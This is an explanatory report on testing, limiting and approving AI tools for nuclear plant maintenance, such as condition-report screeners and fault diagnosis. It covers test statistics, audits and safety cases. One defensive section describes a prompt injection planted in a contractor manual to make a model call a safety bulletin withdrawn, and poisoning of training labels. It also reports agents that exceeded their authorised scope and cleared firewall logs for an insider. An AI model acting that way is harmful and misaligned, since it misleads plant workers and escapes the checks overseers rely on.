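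A one-way link still lets false data out. In an experiment on Purdue University's research reactor, Dahm and colleagues falsified readings on the protected side, and the false values travelled through the link to the monitoring software. The software they developed nearly always recognised the attacks, but they assumed that the attacker couldn't tamper with the software itself. A one-way link also can't stop a person from applying a bad recommendation to the equipment.

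**Conventional checks** are fixed rules in ordinary software that restrict what goes into the AI and what comes out. One rule might reject a physically impossible temperature reading. Another might keep open any report that mentions safety-related equipment, whatever the screener's score. If every output the rules allow is safe, the plant doesn't have to trust the model. This is achievable for a valve position, which has known safe limits, but much harder for text. For example, a report about a dripping ceiling may not mention the emergency pump underneath, so the equipment rule would miss it.

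**Small separate modules** make faults easier to find and contain. If ranking, merging and coding are separate programs, the plant can switch off a faulty merging program and keep using the other two. Updating one program also leaves the others as the plant tested them. But each module may use the previous one's errors without checking them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies, describes how false output from one component can spread through a chain of others this way.

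**A diverse backup** does the same job by a different method. Suppose the screener misses 5% of serious reports, or six of the plant's 120 a year, and a simple keyword list misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, only 1.5% of serious reports get past both, or fewer than two a year. But if the screener misses vaguely worded reports that also contain no keywords, the backup may catch none of the six. A second language model would probably be a worse backup than its accuracy suggests, because it would tend to miss the same reports as the first. Every added check also produces more false alarms, which someone has to read.

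**A manual route** keeps the work going when the tool is off or behaves strangely. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for returning to work without AI. This works only if enough people can still do the job. In a SANS Institute survey, 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The survey covered industrial operations in general, and sorting reports by hand is easier than running equipment that way. Still, staff at a plant that hasn't sorted reports by hand since the tool arrived don't know how many their committee can handle. Screening by hand for one day a month would show them and keep them in practice.

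### Manipulated documents and supplier access

Any worker at a plant can file a condition report. Safety depends on this openness, but it also lets hundreds of people put text in front of the model. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. For example, a contractor's manual might contain a line in white type telling the model to describe a safety bulletin as withdrawn. A mechanic who asks about a valve covered by the bulletin would see only the model's answer, not the hidden line. In data poisoning, an attacker changes the training data, perhaps by relabelling old reports of boric acid as housekeeping issues.

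Read-only access doesn't stop either attack, because both work through the information the tool gives people. The plant can restrict the search tool to documents from its controlled library and keep a protected copy of the training data so that it can detect changes. It can't restrict who writes condition reports in the same way, so the better protection for those is the rule that keeps reports on safety-related equipment open.

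Agents need tighter limits because they can take actions as well as answer questions. In one scenario from the six agencies' guidance, a company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. An insider asks it to install an update and clear the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving agents only the access their tasks require and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that collects old work orders for a planner might meet that standard, but one that chooses the precautions for work on an emergency pump would not.

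*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in tests and deployments in 2026, and that US agencies urged developers in October to strengthen the barriers around models under test. A plant should therefore enforce an agent's limits through permissions and network barriers that the agent can't change, and not rely on written instructions.

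A vendor that can update a model remotely can change the tool after the plant has approved it, and so can anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems. Running the software on site, as Diablo Canyon does, removes the need for a constant outside connection, but updates still have to come from outside. CISA and its partners recommend contracts that require the vendor to disclose which AI features a product contains and where its models run. They also recommend that operators be able to switch those features off, and that vendors tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice. Such warnings matter most when many plants share a model.

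All this guidance is voluntary, and much of the underlying advice is older than AI. On 30 November 2026 CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents against critical infrastructure, among other targets. With the agents, attackers can work faster and on a larger scale, but they use the same methods and exploit the same weaknesses, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA recommended measures such as dividing networks into separate parts and restricting access.

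### Do the limits remove the benefit?

How much value a tool loses when its actions are limited depends on where its benefit comes from. A vendor may object that a tool which can't change anything, and whose output passes through fixed rules, saves too little work to be worth buying. In the fictional generator assessment, however, the aims are a 30-day warning of failures, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The software can contribute to all three by reading data, without controlling the generator.

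Version 3 of the screener closes 7,200 reports a year, about seven of them serious. Suppose 1,200 of the closed reports, including six of the serious ones, name safety-related equipment. A rule that keeps those 1,200 open would give the committee about five more reports to read each working day. The tool would still close 6,000 reports, five-sixths as many as before, and only one of them would be serious. These numbers are invented, and the rule would keep fewer serious reports open if workers often left out the equipment number. A plant can get its own numbers by running the rule on last year's reports.

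Grosvenor and colleagues go further and claim that limits need not reduce accuracy. In their system, AI models propose actions, fixed rules can block them, and the final decision is based on validated physics. It scored highest of five methods at estimating the risk of collisions in orbit. However, they developed the system themselves, and using it to control reactors is still largely a research goal. Orbital predictions can also be checked against equations, but no equation can determine whether "gland dripping" is serious.

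Limiting a tool does remove some benefits. A read-only screener can't fill in the repair schedule, and a diagnostic tool behind a one-way link can't request another sensor reading. Limits can even reduce safety if they keep out a tool that would protect people. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of AI that takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material. The risk that it damages the enclosure may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid. At the other extreme, the regulators expect that some failures would be so serious that using AI would be very hard to justify. Between these extremes, removing a limit requires evidence of how often the tool is wrong without it.

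## Testing the tool and what the results can prove

A plant can measure how often a screener is wrong by running it on condition reports whose correct category is already known and counting the mistakes. How well that error rate predicts the screener's performance on next year's reports depends on where the test reports came from and how many of them were serious.

### What the test data must represent

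The test should contain the same mix of work that the tool will handle in use, including the awkward cases. For the screener, that means reports from both units and all shifts, reports from the rush during refuelling, and notes like "gland dripping" with no equipment number. Results from one quiet spring quarter would not show how well the screener performs in busier periods.

The correct answers need to be chosen as carefully as the reports. The screening committee's past decisions are the easiest to obtain, but they include its mistakes. A better method is to have two experienced people classify each report separately, without seeing the tool's output, and a third settle their disagreements. If the first two disagree on 5% of the reports, a measured error rate of 1% is very weak evidence of the tool's accuracy.

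Serious faults are scarce in plant records, largely because crews replace most parts before they fail. Of the hypothetical plant's 12,000 reports a year, 120 are serious, and these are spread over so many kinds of fault that some kinds may not appear once in a decade. A program that labelled every report minor would be right 99% of the time, so the plant has to measure the screener's errors on serious reports separately.

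Developers try to fill the gap with simulators, deliberately damaged parts and research reactors. The intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* has built a benchmark on real readings from Purdue University's research reactor, which can record more than 2,000 signals every second. Further data may cover conditions that nobody could create in a working power plant. But data from a research reactor can't show how a power plant's turbine wears.

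### A pump monitor tested on a simulator

NRC researchers have published one of the more detailed tests of a maintenance tool. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) trained two models to monitor the two recirculation pumps of a boiling water reactor, using only data from a simulator built to train people. An anomaly detector learned from four hours of steady operation at full power. A classifier learned to identify six faults (a runaway and two kinds of seal failure on each pump) from short simulated runs. Each fault had 500 runs, at severities from 0.1% to 50% in steps of 0.1 percentage points.

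The researchers then simulated 27 hours of operation, with a fault in each hour. The detector detected all 27 faults, after 7.4 seconds on average, and the classifier identified every one correctly. To get these results, the team had to double the detector's original threshold, at which it could also flag normal operation. The higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes small faults harder to detect.

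The team also tested a seventh fault, a leaking heat exchanger tube. The detector couldn't distinguish it from normal operation, probably because the leak barely changed the seven measurements they had chosen. A new classifier trained on all seven faults did worse than the original, and adding the leak also affected how it learned the other six.

The perfect score therefore applies to faults the team had thought of in advance. All of them began instantly, from full power. Villarreal and colleagues write that they don't know how the classifier would respond to a fault that develops slowly, as ordinary wear does, or how either model would perform on data from a real plant.

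### How answers leak into training

Test results are also misleading if the model has already been given the answers, or something very close to them, which engineers call leakage. Leakage can come from entries that staff add to a condition report after the investigation, or from the way developers divide their data. In the pump experiment, the researchers shuffled their 3,000 short runs, used 80% for training and kept 10% for the final test. A seal failure of 10.0% severity could be in the training data and one of 10.1% in the test data, and the simulator adds no random noise that would make the two differ more. The classifier's accuracy of 99.92% therefore shows mainly that it can interpolate between training runs. Even the 27 longer runs used severities from the original set, although the faults began at new times.

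Condition reports have the same problem. If fifty workers report one leak and the developer splits the reports at random, forty may end up in the training set and ten in the test set, where they are easy to screen because the tool has already trained on reports of the same leak. The plant should keep all reports of one fault on the same side of the split. It should also train the tool on older years and test it on later ones, because in use the tool will screen reports written after those it trained on.

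Leakage is harder to rule out with language models. Unpublished reports from the plant's own files make a better test than the records from Davis-Besse. The NRC published its account of that case in 2002, and a model trained on public text has very likely processed it, along with the answer.

A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If a vendor fixes the errors it finds and runs the same test again, the score improves partly because the vendor has already seen the test reports. The plant can guard against this by keeping some reports hidden from the vendor.

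### How many clean tests are enough

If a tool fails on a fraction *p* of cases, its chance of getting *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tool that fails on 1% of cases therefore has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests without a failure, so 100 clean tests are weak evidence that a tool's failure rate is below 1%.

To support a claim with 95% confidence, the plant needs enough tests that a tool at the claimed limit would pass them all only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

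*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small *p* this is close to 3 divided by *p*. The last column shows how long the hypothetical plant would take to collect that many serious reports.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Years of serious reports, at 120 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 25 |
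| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 250 |

If one failure is allowed, the plant needs 473 tests instead of 299 to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100. The 95% confidence level means that a tool whose true failure rate is 1 in 100 or worse would pass this test at most one time in twenty, not that the tool has a 95% chance of being good enough.

The table shows why a plant's own records are enough to establish that a screener rarely misses serious reports, but not that it almost never does. Pooling reports from forty plants would cut the time needed from 25 years to less than eight months, but the plants would have to agree on what counts as serious, and their equipment and writing habits differ.

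The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same mix of cases as real use, and that the software stays the same. With AI tools, all three assumptions can fail. Fifty reports of one leak count for little more than one test, because a screener that misreads the first will probably misread the rest. The mix changes when the plant installs a new type of valve or a new contractor describes faults in different words. A vendor's update or a round of retraining produces a different tool, so strictly the count of tests restarts at zero. A plant can quickly rerun its old tests on the new version, but it still has to keep checking the tool on new reports after deployment.

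Even if the pump experiment's 27 simulated runs had been a random sample of real faults, 27 successes would, by the same formula, rule out only failure rates above about 10.5%.

### Auditing reports that nobody read

Nuclearn reported a case in which 87% of 38,000 condition reports, or 33,060, were handled automatically. Suppose the plant has experts read 300 of these, chosen at random, and they find no mistakes. By the formula, up to about 1% of the 33,060, or some 330 reports, could still be wrong.

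If 1% of all reports are serious, as at the hypothetical plant, the original 38,000 include 380 serious ones. The software could have mishandled most of these and still passed an audit of 300 reports without an error, because a random sample of that size would contain at most about three of the mishandled reports. Nothing suggests that Nuclearn's product is that bad, but the audit alone couldn't rule it out.

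Enlarging the sample lowers the limit slowly. Experts would have to read nearly 3,000 reports to bring it down to 33. Sampling the reports where a mistake would do the most harm is more efficient. Suppose 3,000 of the automatically handled reports name safety-related equipment. If experts read 300 of those and find no mistakes, the limit for that group is about 30 wrong reports. The plant still needs a smaller sample of the rest, since workers don't always name the equipment a leak is dripping on.

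The auditors should read the original report without seeing the software's category, because if they see the category they may just agree with it. For some reports, they also need to check the equipment itself, because a report can look minor to every reader and still describe a serious fault.

### Why most alarms can be false

For sensor monitoring, the rate of false alarms can matter as much as the rate of missed faults. Suppose software checks 1,000 sensors once a day, and one real fault appears each month. If the software detects 95% of real faults and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks, it will raise about 30 false alarms for each real fault.

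In a 30-day month, the tool makes 30,000 checks. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 30 of them produce false alarms, while the one real fault produces an average of 0.95 alarms. Real faults account for 0.95 out of 30.95 alarms, or about 3%. An engineer who investigates every alarm will find about 32 false alarms for each real fault, and she may reasonably start to look less carefully.

Most alarms are false because faults are rare, so better detection barely helps. Catching 100% of faults instead of 95% would leave the share of alarms that are real at about 3%, while cutting false alarms to 0.01% of checks would raise it to 24%. For half the alarms to be real, the software could raise a false alarm in only about one check in 32,000. Proving a rate that low would take some 95,000 independent checks without a false alarm. Checking 1,000 sensors once a day would produce that many checks in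 95 days, but they would be far from independent because a sensor that reads normally one day will usually read normally the next.

A plant could require an alarm on two consecutive days before anyone investigates. This would remove most false alarms caused by random noise, but not those with a lasting cause, such as a change to operating conditions the software was not trained on. It would also delay every real alarm by a day. That delay may be acceptable for a slowly wearing bearing but not for a failing pump seal.

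### PRO-AID and the trial review

Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID diagnoses faults with equations instead of learning what each fault looks like. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024) explains that each equation states how certain sensor readings must relate if everything works. The software treats a violated equation as a symptom and infers the fault from which equations fail and which hold.

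If a pipe has three flow meters in a row and the first disagrees with the other two, which agree with each other, the first meter may be faulty. A leak just after it would produce the same pattern. An equation that predicts the flow from the pump's speed and pressure can distinguish the two. If the prediction matches the first meter, that meter is probably working and the pipe is probably leaking. The tool's ability to diagnose faults therefore depends on which sensors the plant has, and testing cannot remove this dependence.

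Argonne later added a language model to explain PRO-AID's diagnosis to operators, and a program between the two restricts the model to facts from PRO-AID. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, the engineers tried the system on a test loop for liquid-sodium equipment, where it diagnosed a faulty sensor and explained the problem. They took this to show that it can be trusted in complex systems. The test does show that the parts work together on real equipment, but one success in one trial can't rule out a failure rate of 95%.

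A plant would have to test the language model and the diagnostic tool together as well as separately, since the model can garble a correct diagnosis or make a wrong one sound convincing. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) uses a suitable design for this on a simulated chemical plant. The model chooses one fault from a fixed list, with or without a suggestion from an outside diagnostic tool, so the experimenters can see what the suggestion adds.

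In the trial review by Argonne, Sandia and the NRC, Vilim and colleagues also assessed PRO-AID in two steps. The first was a readiness check, with four levels for each of five topics. For performance, the levels from lowest to highest are "unknown", tested on a broad benchmark, tested on the specific task, and tested with the people who will use the tool. Many vendors' claims about nuclear AI would probably not rate above the second level.

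In the safety evaluation that followed, the reviewers asked many questions, including how the developers had divided their data, how accuracy varied with each input, and what happened when they removed a faulty sensor. They also asked how to check whether the tool's probabilities were calibrated, meaning that when it gives a fault an 80% probability, the fault should be present about 80% of the time.

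Another question was how to choose the starting probabilities, meaning how common each fault is before anyone looks at the readings. Suppose the readings are ten times as likely with a worn seal as with a blocked line, but blocked lines are twenty times as common as worn seals. A blocked line is then twice as likely to be the cause, but an engineer who thought the two faults equally common would inspect the seal first.

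The September 2025 presentation gave no accuracy figure for the tool, so the exercise is evidence about how to review such software but not about how well PRO-AID works. Vilim and colleagues left the hardest step to future work: deriving the accuracy a tool needs from its effect on the safety of the whole system. Without that step, a plant could measure an error rate of 2% and not know whether it is low enough.

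### Testing software that inspects welds

NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a short talk by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on evaluating automated analysis of inspection data. Weld software is in some ways easier to test than a screener, because engineers can make sample welds with cracks of known size and position. If the software finds all 29 cracks in a test, the plant can claim with 95% confidence that the software detects at least 90% of cracks like those. To claim at least 95% detection with the same confidence, the plant needs a test in which the software finds all 59 cracks.

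The results apply only to flaws like those in the test. Testing on large, clean cracks in new steel overstates the tool's ability to find the small, branching cracks that a plant needs to detect in old, awkwardly shaped welds. The test should therefore report detection separately by crack size, and each size needs its own 29 or 59 samples. The test also has to include the analyst who works with the software's prompts.

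### What language models got wrong in plant documents

Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, tested whether a retrieval-augmented language model could help staff write an application to raise a reactor's permitted power. They gave it 6,662 pages about the Farley plant in Alabama. Their opening example worked, but they had written the question by rewording a passage in the documents, which made the passage easy to find. They then showed five ways the system could fail. Most of the questions concerned the containment building and the water sprays that lower its pressure after a pipe break.

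| Question | Answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| What pressure is the containment designed for? | 55 pounds per square inch | The figure came from a generic template. Farley's own figure is 54. |
| The same, as a search phrase | 54, citing a table | The table does not contain the figure. |
| Do the sprays keep the pressure below the design limit? | Yes, with an explanation | The search had found only irrelevant text, so the model answered from its training. |
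| Do the sprays raise or lower the peak pressure? | They lower it | The model expanded MSLB, a main steam line break, as "Minor Stationary Leak". |
| What does MSLB stand for? | "I don't know" | The search had found nothing relevant. |

A test that marked only the final answer would pass three of these five answers. Such a tool's score therefore depends heavily on whether examiners also check the citations and supporting statements. The one wrong number was off by less than 2%, but it overstated what the building was designed to withstand. The refusal was arguably the best of the five, because the user knew to look elsewhere.

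Mapes and colleagues worded some questions specifically to produce failures, so the examples don't give an error rate, but an approver can use them as a list of things to test for. *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) adds another item to that list, reporting that a tool for licensing documents needed work on distinguishing a safety limit, which a plant must never exceed, from a normal operating range. The two have the same units and often appear on the same page.

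Larger tests exist but are still small by the formula's standard. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) reports high accuracy on 60 questions about a nuclear system. Even 60 correct answers out of 60 would be consistent with a true error rate of nearly 5%.

### The dispute over quantifying AI failure

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that no method can quantify an AI component's failure probability, and that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone can't give any significant assurance of their safety. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because the limit of 1 in 100 from 299 clean tests applies only to cases like the ones in the test. The regulators are concerned with how a component behaves in everything it may meet inside a plant, including situations nobody thought to test.

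Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that a number is possible. They propose a certificate in two stages. First, a public authority fixes the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of variation in the inputs that the certificate will cover, such as glare on a camera. Then a statistical method called RoMA tests the model without needing access to its inner workings:

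1. It takes an input that the model classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies.
2. For each copy, it records how much confidence the model gives to the strongest wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a bell curve, and rescales them if they don't.
4. It uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.

An extension repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The model passes if the resulting upper limit is no higher than the figure the authority set.

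There is some evidence that RoMA's estimates are accurate. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA came within 1% of the true probabilities in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test with typing errors in a language model's input, the scores did not fit a bell curve, so the formal guarantee did not apply, but the estimates were still off by at most 0.17 percentage points.

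Those margins are small for a model that fails in several per cent of cases, but far too large for a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. Levy and Perl borrow that limit from aviation for their worked example, an automatic braking system for cars. On a bell curve, one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average. A few thousand samples contain nothing that far out, so the result depends on the assumption that the data still follow the curve there.

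The margin for sampling error is a further obstacle. Levy and Perl say that a developer can use a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate the required sample size in advance. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would require about 2.3 billion billion samples, which would take some 73,000 years at a million images a second. The example also sets the limit per hour, but the method measures failures per altered image, and a camera may take many thousands of images in an hour. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and agree that a full validation would need a real system.

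For a screener, though, the main difficulty is that the method starts from inputs the model already gets right. It then tests whether small changes to those inputs change the answer. It could show that "gland driping" gets the same category as "gland dripping", but it couldn't show how often the screener misjudges correctly spelled reports, because it leaves out the ones the screener gets wrong. The certificate also doesn't cover inputs outside the agreed range, such as a report of a new kind of leak.

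The regulators' position is right for the very low failure rates that safety systems need, but it is not a reason for a plant to measure nothing. A few dozen cases are enough to expose a screener that misses one serious report in five, and an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the miss rate for a well-described stream of reports is useful evidence for a safety case. Idaho National Laboratory has also worked on a reliability analysis for control systems that include machine learning, so the methods may improve. Levy and Perl's best idea, which needs no new statistics, is for the plant to set the acceptable miss rate before the test so that nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the result.

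### What explanations and formal proof add

An explanation of a tool's results can reveal that the tool is right for the wrong reason. Suppose a screening tool has learned that reports from one supervisor are usually serious, because he runs the emergency pump crew. The tool will score well until he changes jobs. The test score would not reveal this, but a display of which words or fields influenced each result might do so in an afternoon.

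VIPER, the pump diagnosis program, has such a display. Walker and colleagues describe how it shows which measurements mattered most to a diagnosis and how present readings compare with past ones, so that the operator can check the result. One of its techniques, LIME, relates a model's inputs to its outputs, so the explanation is an estimate of what the model did and can be wrong. PRO-AID's explanations are stronger evidence because they come from the same equations that produced the diagnosis.

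Some researchers examine the model's internal workings instead. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) trained a small language model on questions and answers about boiling water reactors, then switched off the six neurons in one layer whose activity had changed most. Training had raised the model's score from 0.027 to 0.150, and switching off all six neurons lowered it to 0.139.

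The statistically significant drop shows that these neurons contribute. But it removed only about 9% of what the model had gained, so most of the new ability must lie elsewhere. The score measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and Lee notes that it doesn't capture factual accuracy. An answer that gave the wrong pressure could score nearly full marks. Work of this kind may one day help verify a model, but an approver couldn't use it to accept one now.

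Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated condition for every input in a given range. Where it works, it is better evidence than any number of tests. Researchers have used it to prove safety properties of collision-avoidance networks. However, the calculation can become harder extremely quickly as the network grows, and Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. The method also requires the model's internal numbers, which vendors of commercial models rarely disclose.

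A proof also covers only what engineers can state as a precise condition. They can do this for "the valve never opens beyond 80%" but not for "every serious report gets a high priority", because no formula defines a serious report. They can still use proof on the ordinary software around the model. For example, they could prove that the screener never closes a report containing the number of a safety-related pump. That would hold for every future report and after every update to the model, provided the worker wrote the number down.

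## Writing the safety case and having it reviewed independently

After a plant has defined its screener, studied the hazards and run the tests, someone still has to justify approving the tool by arguing from the resulting documents that the plant can use it safely. Engineers call this argument, together with its evidence, a safety case. It covers a stated use in a stated setting, so a case for version 1 of the screener does not carry over to version 2.

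### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

Engineers introduced such arguments in the 1970s and have organised them as trees since the 1990s, as Bloomfield and Rushby recount in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The top of the tree is a claim, a statement that is either true or false, such as "The train is safe" in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). Narrower claims support the top one, and the bottom of the tree is evidence, the record of an observation or experiment. An argument at each junction explains why the lower items justify the one above. A defeater is a doubt that would invalidate part of the tree if it proved correct.

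Suppose the claim is that a screener misses few serious reports, and the evidence is a test on 300 old reports. In its argument, the plant has to explain why those 300 resemble next year's reports. If the plant has installed a new type of valve since the old reports were written, that is a defeater. The plant could answer it by testing the screener on reports about the new valve, or by sending those reports straight to a person.

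### A safety case for version 2

Version 2 of the hypothetical screener sets each report's priority, which takes effect at the end of the next working day unless someone objects. The plant uses its own screening record as the standard for judging version 2. Experts reread the reports that the screening committee had ranked as minor last year and found three that were serious. The top claim is therefore that, in a year at this plant, version 2 leaves no more than three serious reports at minor priority. All figures are invented.

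| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The screener ranks at most 1 in 25 serious reports as minor. | It ranked 6 of 300 as minor, in a test on reports the vendor had never had. | Next year's reports may differ from the 300. |
| 2. Staff object to at least 40% of these errors before the priority takes effect. | In a six-week trial, staff objected to 30 of 50 errors that the plant had planted. | Staff knew about the trial, and errors were much more common than in real use. |
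| 3. If the screener returns nothing, the report reaches a person the same day. | Engineers switched the tool off unannounced and filed 40 badly formatted reports. All of them reached the committee. | The drill did not take place during refuelling. |
| 4. The tool in use is the one the plant tested. | The contract bars unapproved updates, and a program compares the model with the tested copy every night. | The comparison covers the model but not the settings around it. |

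Six errors in 300 is 2%, but allowing for chance, the true rate could be about 4%. At that rate the screener would misrank just under five of the year's 120 serious reports. If staff object to 40% of those errors, just under three remain, and the top claim holds.

The argument also needs a fifth claim, that a serious report can't end up at minor priority in any other way. The hazard analysis shows that the vendor's option for merging duplicates could put a serious report inside a minor one, so the plant switches the option off. The count also treats all serious reports as equally important, so the plant keeps the fixed rule that limits minor priority for safety-related equipment.

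Claim 2 is the weakest part of the argument. The trial contained 50 errors in 30 working days, so staff had more than one a day to find. In real use there would be about one every ten weeks, and people check less when a tool is nearly always right. If staff caught only 20% of the errors, nearly four serious reports a year would stay at minor priority and the top claim would be false.

One repair is to make the screener more cautious, so that it ranks fewer reports as minor. If it misranked only two of 300 serious reports, the upper limit would be about 2.5 a year, and the top claim would hold even if nobody ever objected. However, the committee would have to deal with more harmless reports at high priority, and the plant would need 300 new reports to test the adjusted screener.

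### Arguing towards a chosen conclusion

The main criticism of safety cases is that people write them to support a system their employer already wants to use. Confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes, then affects which evidence they look for and how they interpret it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that some people consider this an endemic weakness of safety cases. Without writing anything false, an engineer who wanted version 2 could report that staff caught 60% of the planted errors and leave out that the staff knew about the trial.

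Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's attempt to counter this bias while people write the case, and not only when outsiders read it at the end. One of its rules is that evidence must do more than agree with a claim. It must also be less likely to appear if the claim is false. A measure devised by Kemeny and Oppenheim expresses this as

weight = (*t* − *f*) / (*t* + *f*)

where *t* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *f* is the probability if the claim is false. The weight is near zero for useless evidence, close to 1 for strong evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim.

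Suppose the claim is that staff read the reports before they let a priority stand, and the evidence is that they object to 1% of priorities. That rate might have a probability of 0.8 if they read everything and the screener is usually right. It is about as likely if they have stopped reading and object only when a colleague phones, so its weight is about zero, however reassuring it looks. Catching 30 of 50 planted errors might have a probability of 0.6 if staff read the reports but only 0.05 if they don't, which gives a weight of about 0.85. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend words such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers, because the probabilities are personal judgements.

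A second rule is that the lower claims should guarantee the one above them wherever possible. The screener's case needs its fifth claim because the other four could all be true and the conclusion still be false.

The method also requires the team to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence, and to record what it did about each. Some make the evidence less reliable, as when staff know about a trial. Others contradict the claim, such as a log in which a leaking emergency pump stayed at minor priority for a month. The team has to show that the doubt is mistaken, or change the tool or the safety case. Some doubts will remain, and someone has to examine and knowingly accept them.

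Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. A countercase for version 2 might start from the access logs. If staff opened only one in ten of the reports ranked as minor, they could hardly catch 40% of the errors among them. An approver who reads both cases can see what the safety case left out.

These remedies have limits. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied the method to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and found that practitioners still have to choose how much confidence is enough. A team that wants approval can choose a low threshold, so it should set the threshold before it has the results. It can also fill its record with doubts that are easy to dismiss. Bloomfield and Rushby argue from experience and from the philosophy of knowledge, not from an experiment showing that the method prevents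 bad approvals. Still, asking whether the evidence would look any different if the claim were false takes very little effort, and it shows the weakness of the 1% objection rate.

### A method for machine learning

Assurance 2.0 applies to any system, so it offers little specific guidance on training data. The University of York's method, AMLAS, fills that gap with six stages that run alongside development. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), provides a template for the argument at the end of each stage.

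| Stage | What it would mean for the screener |
|---|---|
| Scoping | State what the screener must achieve, and what people and fixed rules contribute |
| Safety requirements | Turn this into limits that a test can measure |
| Data | Justify the choice of reports for training and testing |
| Learning | Explain the choice of model and how developers trained it |
| Verification | Test the model against the limits |
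| Deployment | Connect it to the plant's systems and test the whole |

The second stage turns vague aims into precise requirements. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must locate pedestrians correctly. For the model, this means that the box it draws around each person may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. For the screener, "serious reports must not wait" becomes a miss rate of at most 1 in 25, perhaps with separate limits for refuelling and for reports that name no equipment.

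AMLAS also requires the team to account for human checks, and for the effect of automation bias on them, when it sets these limits. If the plant counts on staff to catch 40% of the tool's errors, it can accept a miss rate of 1 in 25, but without that check it needs 1 in 40. The plant therefore has to decide openly how much to rely on staff. Otherwise, it might discover only later that the tool was never accurate enough without them.

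The method covers only the machine-learning component and assumes that the requirements it starts from are correct. A vendor could therefore complete all six stages for a limit of 1 in 25 while the plant's staff caught nothing. AMLAS is also aimed mainly at models that learn from labelled examples before use, such as a text classifier trained on old condition reports. It suits a general-purpose language model less well because the plant can't examine most of that model's training data. AMLAS also involves considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

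A safety case also goes out of date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents software that regenerates parts of the argument when the results of a mathematical check change, and tries it on an imagined robot that inspects a nuclear store. The paper also proposes reopening a claim when monitoring shows that one of its assumptions has failed. A plant could check claim 2 this way by inserting a few deliberate errors every month. Software can flag the claim, but a person still has to decide whether the plant may keep using the tool.

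### RegLab's mock safety case

In April 2026 the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) published the results of RegLab, a regulatory sandbox in which regulators, plant operators and developers worked through a safety case together. A regulatory sandbox lets people examine a new technology without a real licence at stake. *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023), from the British regulator ONR, describes a similar earlier exercise with mock cases developed by the consultancy Adelard. The advice that followed included introducing AI in phases.

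About 30 people met in Toronto in October 2025 for one of RegLab's two workshops, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They came from organisations in Canada, France, Japan, Korea, Spain, Britain and the United States. The seven public bodies supporting the project include the Canadian, British and American regulators that wrote the 2024 joint paper on AI.

The participants imagined an AI system that monitors live data from many sensors and looks for unusual plant behaviour. Its aims were to detect faults early, track the plant's risk as it changes, schedule maintenance according to risk, and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits. They then developed a mock case covering safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards (measures against diverting nuclear material to weapons).

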